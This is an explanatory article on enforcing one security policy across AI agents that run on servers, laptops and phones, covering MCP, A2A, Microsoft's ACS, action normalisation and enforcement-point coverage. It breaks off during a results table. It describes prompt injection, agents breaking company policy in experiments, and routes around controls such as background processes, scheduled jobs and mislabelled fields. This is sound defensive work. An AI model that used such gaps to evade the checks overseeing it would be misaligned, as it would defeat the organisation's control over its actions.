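# Enforcing One Security Policy Across AI Agents on Different Platforms

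## Agents, platforms and the parts of a policy system

A security policy for AI agents is a set of explicit rules about which actions the agents may take, on what, for whom and under which conditions. An organisation with one agent can build the rules into it, but many organisations run several. Different teams have built these agents with different software on servers, laptops and phones, and the agents pass tasks, data and tools to one another. Enforcing one policy across them means that a rule has the same effect regardless of which agent proposes an action, which machine it runs on or how the task reached it. This is a problem in access control, an old branch of computer security, but it involves programs whose next action nobody has specified in advance.

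For example, a company might run three agents. A coordinator agent on a server splits staff requests into tasks and assigns them. A coding agent works in a terminal on an engineer's laptop, where it edits files and runs commands. The third agent operates a phone by reading the screen and tapping on it, because some of the company's suppliers offer only a mobile app. The rule that payroll data may not leave the company applies to all three.

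### Agents, tools and frameworks

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool (a file reader, a web search, a shell) and gives its arguments, such as a file path or search terms. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next call.

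That surrounding software is the agent framework, the library or runtime that developers use to build an agent and that runs its loop of model calls and tool calls. Well-known examples are LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Most frameworks let developers insert checks, but each has its own mechanism: OpenAI's Agents SDK has guardrails, Semantic Kernel has filters, and LangChain has callback handlers. Microsoft, which proposed a portable policy format in June 2026, says companies therefore have to rewrite the same policy for every framework they use, and their security teams have no single place to write or audit the rules.

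The terminal is the device or command-line session in which an agent runs, such as a server, a laptop shell or a phone. It determines how much the agent can do outside the tools the company has prepared for it. An agent with a shell can start any program the engineer could start, and an agent that operates a screen can press any button on it.

### How agents reach tools and each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, such as access to a database. The host, the application that runs the agent, creates one client for each server to exchange messages with it. A tool call is a short structured message. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request contains the tool name `get_weather` and one argument, the location, and the server returns a line of text about the weather.

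Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining consent, but the protocol does not supply the policies. Servers can attach labels to their tools, such as a hint that a tool is read-only. In a March post on these labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) pointed out that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

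The protocol's main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Since that release, every request is self-contained, and web requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a network gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. This helps only a little with the payroll rule. The header shows that an agent called `send_email`, but the gateway needs the call's arguments to tell whether the message contains payroll data, and the header includes those only if the server's developer has chosen to copy them there.

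Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for connecting one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* describes it as a way for agents from different organisations and frameworks to delegate tasks without sharing their internal workings. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task has an identifier and a state, messages carry the content of the exchange, and artifacts are what the task produces.

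A coordinator that hands a task to another agent through A2A can learn whether the task is in progress, waiting for input or complete, but the protocol gives it no information about the tools, memory or model behind that agent. So the coordinator cannot tell from A2A messages whether the agent has e-mailed a payroll file during the task. *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, therefore treats MCP and A2A as interoperability protocols to which organisations must add their own security controls.

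### Why a rule in a prompt is only a request

The easiest way to apply the payroll rule is to write it into each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. But nothing then checks the model's output before it reaches the tool, so if the model does not follow the rule, the tool runs anyway.

Attackers can cause this deliberately through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between the two.

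In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing the recruiter's model to approve it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability to prompt injection, and advises designers to use safeguards that do not depend on a language model to limit what the system can do.

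Models have become much harder to fool since then. The Decoder reported that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, against 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. That may well be good enough for one agent doing low-stakes work, but a company-wide rule has to hold for the company's weakest model, because an attacker can choose which agent to send the document to.

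Agents also violate policy when no attacker is present. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models office tasks in which the obvious way to comply with a user's request broke company policy. In one task, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one of its three files is a pay-planning document that only managers and the personnel department may read. With a prompt that only urged efficiency, the models violated policy in 286 of 300 risky runs. When Wu and Gong added the policy rules to the prompt, the number fell to 122.

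Violation rates varied widely around this average. Under the same rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke policy in 15 of its 60 risky cases and the small GPT-5.4 nano in 51. It would be unfair to blame all of these violations on models ignoring their instructions, because the experimenters withheld the facts needed to apply the rules, such as which file carried a restriction. But identical text had very different effects on different models, which matters to anyone who wants one policy across many agents.

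*SOCpilot* (2026) found a similar split in plans for responding to security incidents. Models from different providers broke the same written policy at different rates, and a deterministic check on their proposals brought all the rates close to zero. All the violations involved two rules that require human approval for certain steps, and such rules are among the easiest for a program to check.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tried the same remedy on a benchmark of airline customer service. There the cancellation tool will cancel any reservation that exists, and the airline's conditions for cancelling appear only in a text that the model has instructions to follow. In 78 per cent of the failures of a cheap model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. The researchers then put four short programs, which they call gates, in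 front of the tools that change the database. Each gate computes a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

without calling any model. Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the gain recurred in a second, larger set of runs. The stronger gpt-5.2 also proposed changes that the gates rejected, in 43 of 250 runs. One gate produced nearly all of the improvement, while another was right in only 5 per cent of its refusals. A gate applies a badly written rule just as reliably as a good one.

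### From a proposed action to a decision

Larger systems divide such a gate into two components. The enforcement point is where the system holds a proposed action, then carries it out or refuses it. The decision point evaluates the policy for that action and returns allow or deny. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, which makes it possible to write a rule once for several agents.

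Suppose a manager asks the coordinator to send last month's overtime figures to an outside accountant. The model writes a call to `send_email` with the accountant's address and a payroll file attached.

1. A wrapper around the e-mail tool, which is the enforcement point here, catches the call before the tool runs.
2. The wrapper sends a description of the call to the decision point. In the system that Shaw built, the description names the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, any destination and a few counts of recent calls.
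3. The decision point evaluates every rule for that role. The payroll rule fails, so the result is deny.
4. Before it returns the result, the decision point writes an audit record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) specifies the contents: the input, the result of every rule, the version of the policy, and an identifier that matches the record to the request.
5. The wrapper withholds the call from the e-mail tool and gives the model a refusal, and the model can look for another way to do the task.

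Real systems add refinements. Both *No Decision Without a Record* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) have a third outcome, which sends the action to a person for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes telling the decision point whether an instruction came from the user or from content the agent retrieved. The decision point could then distinguish the manager's request from an identical one hidden in an e-mail.

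Designers must also decide what happens when no usable decision arrives, for example because the network is down. A fail-closed enforcement point refuses the action, which can halt legitimate work across the company, while a fail-open one allows it, suspending the policy for as long as the fault lasts. Shaw's system fails open by default and raises an alert, and the airline gates of Reddy and colleagues also let a call proceed if the gate crashes. That default looks wrong for payroll data, because nobody can recall a file after it has been sent.

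The design comes from operating-system security. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access, and a reference monitor is the component through which every access must pass. *Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to agents with a monitor that handles every incoming and outgoing event on the host machine. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies it to system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, and distinguishes this from tools that observe events and react afterwards.

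*Kairos* also points out that a classical monitor must allow or refuse an action as soon as an agent proposes it, often without good information about where the instruction came from or what the user intended. The monitor may then allow an action it should refuse, or refuse one it should allow. Kairos therefore holds uncertain effects in a staging area and decides on them only when they would become irreversible.

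Agents also change what a policy system has to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that older designs, such as NIST's SP 800-207, put the enforcement point between a user and a resource. The company's coordinator may be allowed to read the payroll file because it prepares reports for the finance department. The rule covers what the coordinator does next, so the system has to check that action.

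Shaw lists four common places for the policy check: a wrapper inside the agent's own process, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. A company with several kinds of agent will probably need checks in more than one of these places, and will then need to test whether they make the same decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a check's position determines which operations are visible to it and which effects it can block.

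The decision point usually contains a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules on structured input. Two widely known engines are Open Policy Agent, whose rules are written in a language called Rego, and Cedar, which AWS recommends for enforcing boundaries between agents at the tool layer. Given an input with the fields "data: payroll" and "destination: external", an engine with the company's rule always returns deny. Something outside the engine has to produce those two fields. Microsoft points out that these engines have no model of an agent's loop, meaning they do not determine when to consult the policy, what information to collect first, or how to carry out the verdict.

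### How one rule can fail to hold everywhere

The company could therefore have a correct payroll rule and a sound engine and still lose the data in several ways, each of which needs a separate fix.

The same action can be described to the decision point in different ways. The coordinator's e-mail call names a recipient and an attachment, the coding agent's upload is a line of shell text, and the phone agent's is a tap at a pair of screen coordinates, so a rule about recipients matches only the e-mail call. The policy system can also miss an action, as when the coding agent starts a script that sends the file over a connection no enforcement point covers. Delegation can remove limits, for example if the coordinator is allowed to read payroll totals for one report but passes the task on with a password that opens the whole payroll database. Actions that are harmless separately can also cause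 harm together. Suppose the coding agent is allowed to copy salary figures into a shared notes file. The phone agent can later paste those notes into a supplier's chat if nothing marks them as payroll data.

Finally, the judgement can rest on outdated information. The phone may still apply last week's version of the rule because it was offline when the company tightened it. The laptop may keep accepting an approval until tonight even though the finance department withdrew it this morning. Or the accountant may have left the company after the decision point looked her up and found she was on staff, but before the e-mail went out.

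## Describing different actions in one form

An agent can send a payroll file out of the company by calling an e-mail tool, making a web request, running a shell command or tapping through a phone app. No single test works on the raw form of all four actions. The company can write a separate payroll rule for each channel, including any added later, or it can convert every proposed action into one fixed format, called a common action record, before the decision point evaluates it.

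Separate rules tend to fall behind as a system grows. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank support that had a correct authorisation check for sensitive customers' deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never called that check. Microsoft then wrote one rule that could cover all four services because each included the field it tested, `risk_tier`, in its results. On 72 synthetic prompts, the rule cut violations from 8 per cent to zero, while a more defensive prompt only cut them to 6 per cent. This was a small test of one agent, but the fault is common.

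### When two actions count as the same

A common format needs a standard for when two actions should have the same record. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose one for agents that can act through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server. They call each registered way of performing an action a route. A normaliser written for each route converts a concrete action into a canonical effect with ten fields: the person or agent acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the data fields involved, the quantity, the purpose, the sensitivity class of the data, the stored state that the action would change, and the sink, which is the component that makes the change permanent. Every field must be present, even if only to state that it does not apply.

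Take an action a₁ on route r₁ and an action a₂ on route r₂. In simplified notation, the two match at system state S when

norm(r₁, a₁, S) = norm(r₂, a₂, S) = e, and Δ(r₁, e, S) = Δ(r₂, e, S)

Here e is the canonical effect, and Δ is the security-relevant change that follows if the sink carries out the action. The second condition covers actions with the same record but different outcomes. Suppose an engineer can share a code repository through a dialog box or a command, and both produce the record "grant Ana read access". If the command also makes the repository visible to the whole department by default, the two actions do not match. The definition refers to a particular state because what a name refers to can change. Writing to a folder and writing to a shortcut have the same effect only while the shortcut points to that folder.

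Zhu and Wang prove that matched actions receive the same decision if the policy is deterministic and ignores which interface an action came from, because the policy then evaluates the same effect in the same state both times. They also prove that an agent cannot make a forbidden action permissible by re-encoding it for another registered interface. Their results depend on nine assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in the one that requires normalisers to be correct. They point out that without it, a command-line normaliser could drop the recipient field. An internal message and an external one would then produce the same record, so approving one would also approve the other.

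Even matched actions need separate permissions in this scheme. Each ticket the system issues approves an action by one route only. If the agent gets a ticket for the dialog box and uses it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again, because the command may have different defaults.

Zhu and Wang built a reference program with 12 kinds of effect, such as sending a message or deleting a document, and all five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of it, and every one of the 3,464 results matched the expected outcome. That is roughly what one should expect when the scenarios and the program follow the same specification. Their comparison with weaker designs on the same scenarios is more informative:

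| Design | Scenarios classified correctly |
|---|---|
| A check on the graphical interface only | 33.3% |
| One policy applied to common records | 83.1% |
| The full protocol | 100% |

The common record missed 292 scenarios. In 96, the agent switched routes after approval. In another 96, the system's state changed before the action ran, and in the other 100, the agent combined separately permitted actions into a forbidden one. The percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included, so they do not predict results in a real company. The program also received structured events and did not have to parse free-form shell commands, which is much of the difficulty in practice. Its code is private, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

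### The Agent Control Specification

The Agent Control Specification (ACS) is Microsoft's portable policy format from June 2026. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard* is a separate project with the same abbreviation. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, is the enforcement point, and ACS is the decision point. The specification is in public preview, so details may change.

The company writes a manifest, a text file that names its policies and tools and states when the host must consult each policy. There are eight possible moments, which Microsoft calls interception points:

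- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when input arrives from the user
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final answer leaves the agent.

The payroll rule belongs mainly at `pre_tool_call`, the point just before a tool runs. The company could also check after a tool call to keep payroll figures out of the model's input, or at the last point to catch them in a reply.

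At each interception point, the host submits a snapshot, a structured description of the current situation. ACS arranges this into what Microsoft calls the canonical policy input, which contains the name of the interception point, the value under evaluation (such as the arguments of an e-mail call) and the full snapshot. It can also hold the tool's name, clearance and security labels, as well as annotations, which are findings from classifiers or other services that ran beforehand.

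The policy, which can be written in Rego or Cedar, then returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) lists five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. A warning lets the action proceed but leaves a record. Escalation sends the action to an approval service, and the host must refuse the action if no such service is available. A transform verdict replaces the value with an amended one, such as an e-mail with a secret token removed. If ACS itself runs into an error, the verdict is deny.

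Microsoft's main example is an e-mail agent that must not write to people outside the company. The manifest attaches one Rego policy to `pre_tool_call` and specifies where in the snapshot ACS will find the tool's name and arguments. A Python program loads the manifest, submits a call to `send_email` with an outside address, and receives `deny`. A JavaScript program running in Node loads the same manifest, submits the same snapshot, and also receives `deny`.

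This works because both programs load the same decision engine, written in Rust, and the engine stores nothing between calls that could affect a later verdict. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* therefore states that identical inputs will produce identical verdicts, as long as any classifiers also return the same results. Automated tests compare the .NET and Rust versions in the same way. A company can move an agent from one programming language to another without translating its rules, which saves the security team work.

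### AgentEvent, one record for tools and screens

ACS leaves much of the snapshot's content to the host. OpenAgentFlow, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, built for mixed groups of agents, prescribes the fields of the record itself. It converts each proposed action, whether a tap, an API call or a tool call, into an AgentEvent:

e = ⟨s, a, c, τ, o, p, π, m, t⟩

The session s identifies the task, so the actions of several agents working on it can carry the same value. The fields a and c give the agent and the channel, such as a screen controller or a tool backend. The action type τ can be a tap, a text entry or a tool call, for example, and the target o is the app, object or tool it acts on. The payload p holds the content, such as typed text or the body of an e-mail, and the provenance π describes where that content came from. The field m holds further context, which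 for a phone can include the screen contents, and t is the time.

OpenAgentFlow uses this record only for the check. An approved action continues to its usual executor in its original form, so the e-mail tool and the phone do not have to adopt a new format. To add a channel, a developer writes a hook that intercepts actions before they run, and an event builder that fills in the nine fields. The policy engine can stay as it is unless the channel introduces a kind of action that the rules have no term for. Rules and session memory are kept outside the agents, so an administrator can add a rule without changing any agent.

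The enforcement point then checks the event in up to four stages.

1. T1 compares it with explicit rules about permitted tools, forbidden targets and dangerous operations. It can decide at once or mark the action for review.
2. T2 searches the payload for sensitive patterns, and for values that came from a protected source.
3. T3 assesses the meaning of the action with a local check, for which the researchers used a small language model in their benchmark run.
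4. T4 gives a final judgement on actions that T3 could not settle or that T1 marked for review. A larger language model did this in the benchmark run.

All four stages can allow, deny or rewrite an action, and the last two can also escalate it. Chen and colleagues tested the system on three sets of cases:

| Test set | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
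| 300 controlled cases | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| 1,220 benchmark cases | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| 98 Android runs | 90.82% | 82.50% | 3.45% |

The researchers wrote the 300 controlled cases themselves, mostly about data moving between apps or tools. T1 and T2 alone decided 280 correctly, and T2 took less than half a millisecond for 99 per cent of the events it decided. The full system stopped all ten harmless values that only looked sensitive, such as order numbers, and missed eight disguised leaks. AgentSpec, an earlier rule checker, reached 93 per cent when it was given the earlier actions from the same session. OpenAgentFlow got three more cases right than AgentSpec did.

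The 1,220 cases come from AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark of tool calls with their preceding history. A language model made the final decision in every case, 718 at T3 and 502 at T4. When the larger model judged all the cases directly, it got 91.48 per cent right and stopped 11.41 per cent of the safe actions, so the staged design clearly helped. But a benchmark of tool calls is poor evidence that a system can describe both taps and tool calls.

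The Android runs are a better test of that, because 60 of the 100 planned runs used the phone's screen and the others used API or tool calls. Two runs produced no usable record. The system stopped fewer of the unsafe actions in these runs, but some of the misses come from the scoring. In one run, the phone agent got lost and never attempted the forbidden step, but this was scored as a failure to block it. Chen and colleagues reviewed what the agents had done in 50 runs and corrected the labels, which raised accuracy to 92.86 per cent. The same check can therefore run on live taps and tool calls, though the runs covered only emulator tasks and one research system.

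Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a similar conversion for all of a company's AI systems. A function N: E → P maps any runtime event to a request with five parts: principal (who is acting), action, resource, context and metadata. The policy returns allow, deny or approve (a person must consent first), along with a list of obligations such as writing an audit entry. The definition of N gives the form of the request, but not a method for producing it from a screen tap. The paper's stated contributions include no test results, and its abstract offers only a methodology for evaluating such systems, so UPA can be compared with the other designs but adds no evidence that the conversion works.

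### The payroll rule in three channels

With a common record, the company can write its payroll rule once:

deny if operation = send and data = payroll and destination = external

Suppose that all three of its agents are about to break the rule during the same task. The coordinator calls `send_email` with the overtime file attached. The coding agent runs `curl -T overtime.csv https://drop.ledgerfirm.example/`, a command that uploads the file to the outside accountant's server. The phone agent has typed the overtime figures into a supplier's chat and is about to tap the screen at the point (980, 2110). Records built on AgentEvent's nine fields could look like this, with the three values that the rule tests at the bottom:

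| Field | Coordinator | Coding agent | Phone agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | task 417 | task 417 | task 417 |
| Agent | coordinator | coding agent | phone agent |
| Channel | tool | shell | screen |
| Action type | tool call | command | tap |
| Target | ana@ledgerfirm.example | drop.ledgerfirm.example | "Send" button, supplier chat |
| Payload | overtime.csv | overtime.csv | text in the message box |
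| Provenance | payroll folder | payroll folder | payroll database, read at 10:02 |
| Further context | company address list | company server list | screen contents, contact list |
| Time | 10:05 | 10:07 | 10:11 |
| **Operation** | send | send | send |
| **Data** | payroll | payroll | payroll |
| **Destination** | external | external | external |

The records still differ in most of the nine fields. The rule works because they agree in the last three rows. Software for each channel has to derive those three values in its own way. For the e-mail, it can compare the address with the company's domain. For the upload, it must recognise `-T` as the `curl` option for sending a file and then find the server's name in the web address.

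The tap is harder to describe because the action contains only coordinates. The event builder has to read the screen's layout to learn that the point lies on a Send button, what text is in the message box and who will receive it. The app may show the recipient only by first name. A single tap may also not provide enough information, so Zhu and Wang let a normaliser return a complete effect, a request to wait for more input, or a rejection. A normaliser for the chat app could collect the chosen contact and the typed text, then produce a complete record just before the agent taps Send.

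### How far a rule is portable

Microsoft presents ACS as a way to keep the same controls on an agent when it moves to another runtime. The guarantee behind this applies only after a snapshot reaches the decision engine. Each host supplies its own snapshot, and two hosts can describe the same e-mail differently.

A different field name can be enough for a rule to miss a message it should block, as an example in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows. The rule denies a message if the field `to` ends in `@example.net`, which stands for an outside domain, and the default verdict is allow. If the company adds an agent whose e-mail tool calls that field `recipient`, the rule does not apply, so the engine returns allow and the message goes out. An outside address in a `cc` field would also get through, because the rule never tests that field. ACS returns deny when the tool's name is missing from the place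 in the snapshot that the manifest specifies, but the tutorial's manifest does not mark `to` as required.

Microsoft's published rule for the bank agent has the same weakness. If a service omits `risk_tier`, the rule substitutes the value "standard" and does not block the read. A new service that left out the field would reopen the gap the rule closed.

The payroll rule also depends on a data label, which ACS relies entirely on the host to provide. According to Agent Governance Toolkit, the host must track where data came from and put the labels in the snapshot. If the laptop's host labels the overtime file as payroll data and the phone's host does not, the same rule correctly returns deny on the laptop and allow on the phone.

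Microsoft's ACS comes with ready-made adapters for several frameworks, and a company that uses only these will have more uniform snapshots than one whose teams write their own. But the adapters do not standardise the names of a tool's arguments. Two e-mail tools from different developers can still use `to` and `recipient` for the same argument, even with the same adapter. Zhu and Wang's proof applies only if the policy is deterministic and the normalisers are correct. ACS provides a deterministic policy, but much of the work of normalising correctly is left to whoever builds the snapshot.

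### Making the records comparable

One remedy is for the enforcement system to observe the facts itself. OpenAgentFlow, by Chen and colleagues, records sensitive values as they pass through its tool wrappers and screen controllers, and compares later payloads with them. Its rule-based stages do not let an agent's own statement about the origin of data settle a decision. If the contacts tool returns a phone number and another agent then puts it in an e-mail, the system can recognise the number without asking that agent where it came from.

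This removes the dependence on honest agents, but the enforcement system can only recognise data it has seen, in a form it can match. In a test with 50 direct writes of sensitive data that had no recorded source, T1 and T2 missed all 50, but adding a deterministic version of the T3 check caught them all. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 cases at the limits of the method, and the system passed 19. However, five of these contained disguised values and had "allow" as the expected answer, apparently because the labels follow what the matcher can recognise. The 19 passes therefore do not show that the system finds disguised payroll data.

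Conformance tests are a second remedy, provided that they cover how each host builds its snapshot. Microsoft's tests run two versions of the engine on the same snapshot and compare the verdicts, so they cannot detect a host that builds a bad one. To find that fault, the company would have to perform the same action through each channel, such as sending a harmless test file to an outside address, and compare the records that reach the decision point.

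Zhu and Wang come closer to this by giving their normalisers 720 deliberately faulty inputs. Of these, 600 lacked one of the ten required fields, 60 named the wrong command, button handler or tool, and 60 contained the wrong kind of event. The normalisers rejected all 720. Such a test would have exposed the missing `to` field. It would not reveal a field that is present but wrong, as when a normaliser marks every destination as internal. Zhu and Wang treat the correctness of values as a separate obligation for each kind of effect.

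The remaining faults are easier to contain if the system rejects whatever it cannot describe. Zhu and Wang's normalisers return no effect for an action that is malformed, ambiguous or unsupported, and without an effect the agent gets no ticket. A company can do something similar in ACS by reversing the tutorial's default, so that the rule allows an e-mail only if its `to` field contains a company address and its `cc` field is empty or also contains one. An agent that uses `recipient` instead of `to` could then send no e-mail until somebody corrected its adapter. For payroll data, this seems better than risking a leak, because staff notice blocked e-mail quickly but may not notice a leak for months.

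Rejection becomes a bigger problem when agents have a shell. The `curl` command above is easy to read, but the coding agent could also run `./sync.sh`, whose effect depends on the contents of the script and of every program it starts. Zhu and Wang recommend replacing open shell access with a limited set of typed operations or leaving it outside the guarantee, rather than trying to assign a meaning to arbitrary shell programs. Restricting the agent to typed operations removes much of what makes it useful to an engineer. If the shell is left outside the guarantee, the payroll rule does not cover it, and the company needs some other barrier on the laptop, such as a block on outgoing connections.

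## Coverage and agreement among enforcement points

The payroll rule can stop an action only if the action reaches an enforcement point. If there are several enforcement points, they must make the same decision about the same action, or an agent could get a file out through the most lenient one. They must also record the same evidence. If the laptop refuses an upload without recording the attempt, the security team will not know that an agent tried. Coverage, agreement and evidence can fail independently, so it makes sense to test each of them.

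### Where a check can sit

Shaw lists four places for a policy check. A fifth is the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other programs open files and connect to networks. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) measured how many of an agent's actions different kinds of check cover. The table draws on both papers.

| Place | What it receives | What it misses |
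|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | Every argument of a wrapped tool, and the tool's definition | The network address the tool contacts, and anything the agent does without a wrapped tool |
| Pre-tool hook | The tool's name and input, as the coding agent reports them | What a shell command does after the hook has allowed it |
| Gateway before a tool server | The full request to the tool, with its headers | Shell commands, direct connections and tools outside the gateway |
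| Network proxy or sidecar | The destination and contents of web requests | Changes to local files, and programs that run locally |
| Operating system | File paths, program starts and network addresses | The contents of messages, the tool's name and the task |

The kernel has the widest coverage of any enforcement point but gets the least information about each action. It takes part in nearly everything an agent does, but it receives only a file path or a network address, with nothing to identify the task. It also handles events from every other program on the machine. By contrast, a gateway that receives a call to `send_email` gets the recipient and the text, which is most of what the payroll rule needs.

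### How much each place covers

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a web request to a tool server, a shell command or a scheduled job. They call an action checked if it crosses an enforcement point, and prevented if something other than the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. If neither happens, the action has bypassed the controls.

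They first worked out on paper how many of the 15 paths each arrangement would cover. A gateway for web-based tool servers checks one. If the company also routes its local tool servers through the gateway and blocks all other outgoing connections, the gateway checks three paths and the block prevents a fourth. Checks inside the agent's own software cover five. The kernel could check 13, and a fourteenth in some set-ups. It cannot check a tool that changes only the agent's own memory.

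Five paths bypass every arrangement that does not include the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool performs directly inside the agent's process
- requests that go through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent leaves with a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

The hook for the coding agent on the laptop checks tool calls, so it can miss what a background process does later. If the agent runs `./sync.sh` and the hook approves the command, the script can keep running after the call ends and upload the overtime file an hour later.

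The entry for direct file operations is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give a coding agent's built-in file tools as an example, but Shaw's hook is designed to receive the file path before such a tool runs. Such a hook can refuse the call, although it cannot confirm which file the tool then writes to.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions through Pi, a program for running agents, without a language model so that every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and their software compared its record with the control's. Before each run, the software submitted an action that the policy had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused and recorded it. A company could run the same check before relying on a new enforcement point.

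Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened direct connections or read credentials. A check inside Pi handled all seven tool calls but none of the others. Adding Microsoft's gateway gave the system more information about the tool calls but covered no further actions. In a different set-up, a block on outgoing connections stopped both direct connections.

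ActPlane, a kernel control, checked none of the tool calls but seven of the eight other actions. It missed the tool calls because a kernel control checks only the events that its developers have written hooks for. The figure of 13 paths is therefore a maximum, and ActPlane was well below it. Nobody ran ActPlane together with the check inside Pi, but their separate results suggest that the pair would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

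That is a good argument for using both on the laptop, though doing so may not be easy because ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried. Gateways, which cover the least, were the largest group among the products they classified.

The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the other 11 depend on the researchers' analysis. All the runs were on Linux servers, and none of the paths describes an agent that taps through a phone app. An action counted as "checked" if a control evaluated it, even if the control made the wrong decision.

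### The case for sidecars

A company whose agents use different frameworks has good reason to put the policy check outside the agent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts its tool calls, its messages to other agents and its requests to outside services. A central control plane holds the policy and distributes it to the sidecars. Each sidecar decides whether to allow an action, redact part of it, deny it or send it to a person for approval.

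Tran and colleagues start from an old question in network design, which is whether a function belongs in the network or in the machines at its edges. A common answer is to leave it to the edges when only they can perform it completely. Tran and colleagues point out that an agent cannot reliably stop its own leaks, because an attacker who takes control of the agent also controls any check that depends on its reasoning. A sidecar is out of the agent's reach, and the company can place the same sidecar beside agents that it did not build and cannot modify.

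They also draw on Ethane, a 2007 network design in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them. Ethane's policies worked only if all traffic passed through an enforcement point, which is hard to ensure for agents. Tran and colleagues want sidecars to intercept file access and memory operations as well as network traffic. The guardscope runs suggest that sidecars will miss those operations unless the company forces them through the sidecar, since a program that writes to a local disk sends nothing over the network. The phone agent is also hard to cover. If the supplier's chat app encrypts its messages, a network sidecar can see which server the phone contacts but not the overtime figures in the text.

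The design covers only what an agent sends and cannot control data after it leaves the company. An attacker may also be able to mislead a sidecar by manipulating the context the agent supplies. Tran and colleagues acknowledge these limits and offer the architecture, which they have not tested, as a starting point for research.

### Testing whether enforcement points agree

An action should get the same decision whichever check it reaches. Shaw tested this on Oathpost, a system he built in which a wrapper, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook all consult one decision point. He used differential testing, which involves giving the same input to components that should behave alike and comparing the results.

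An enforcement point m can present only some test cases to the decision point without changing what they ask. Shaw calls this set E_m. His first property, "same answer", uses the wrapper as the baseline. For the gateway, the proxy and the hook, it requires

out_m(c) = out_wrapper(c) for every case c in E_m

The outcome, out_m(c), has eight fields: the decision, what happened to the action, the result of every rule in order, any changes to the arguments, any obligations, the risk level, the controls the action satisfied, and the policy version. Two enforcement points therefore fail the test if they deny the same call for different reasons.

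The second property, "same evidence", requires that every call leave exactly one decision event in the audit log, that the event match what the enforcement point sent and the answer it received, and that the enforcement point run the tool only if the answer allowed it.

Shaw counts the cases outside E_m separately, as "not expressible". For example, an ordinary web request has no field for the chain of agents that delegated a task. If the test software left out the chain and sent the rest, the decision point would be evaluating a different case, and a matching answer would prove nothing about the original one. Counting the case as a disagreement would also be wrong, because the enforcement point made no decision about it.

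Oathpost came with 186 test cases, and Shaw generated 1,360 more. The new ones contained unusual numbers, look-alike characters, odd spellings of network addresses and other inputs that programs often interpret differently. They had no expected answers, and the test was only whether the enforcement points agreed. Of the 1,546 cases, 1,540 could go through the decision point:

| Enforcement point | Compared with the wrapper | Different outcome | Not expressible | No decision | Median time per decision |
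|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | baseline | – | – | – | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Pre-tool hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 | 43.9 ms |

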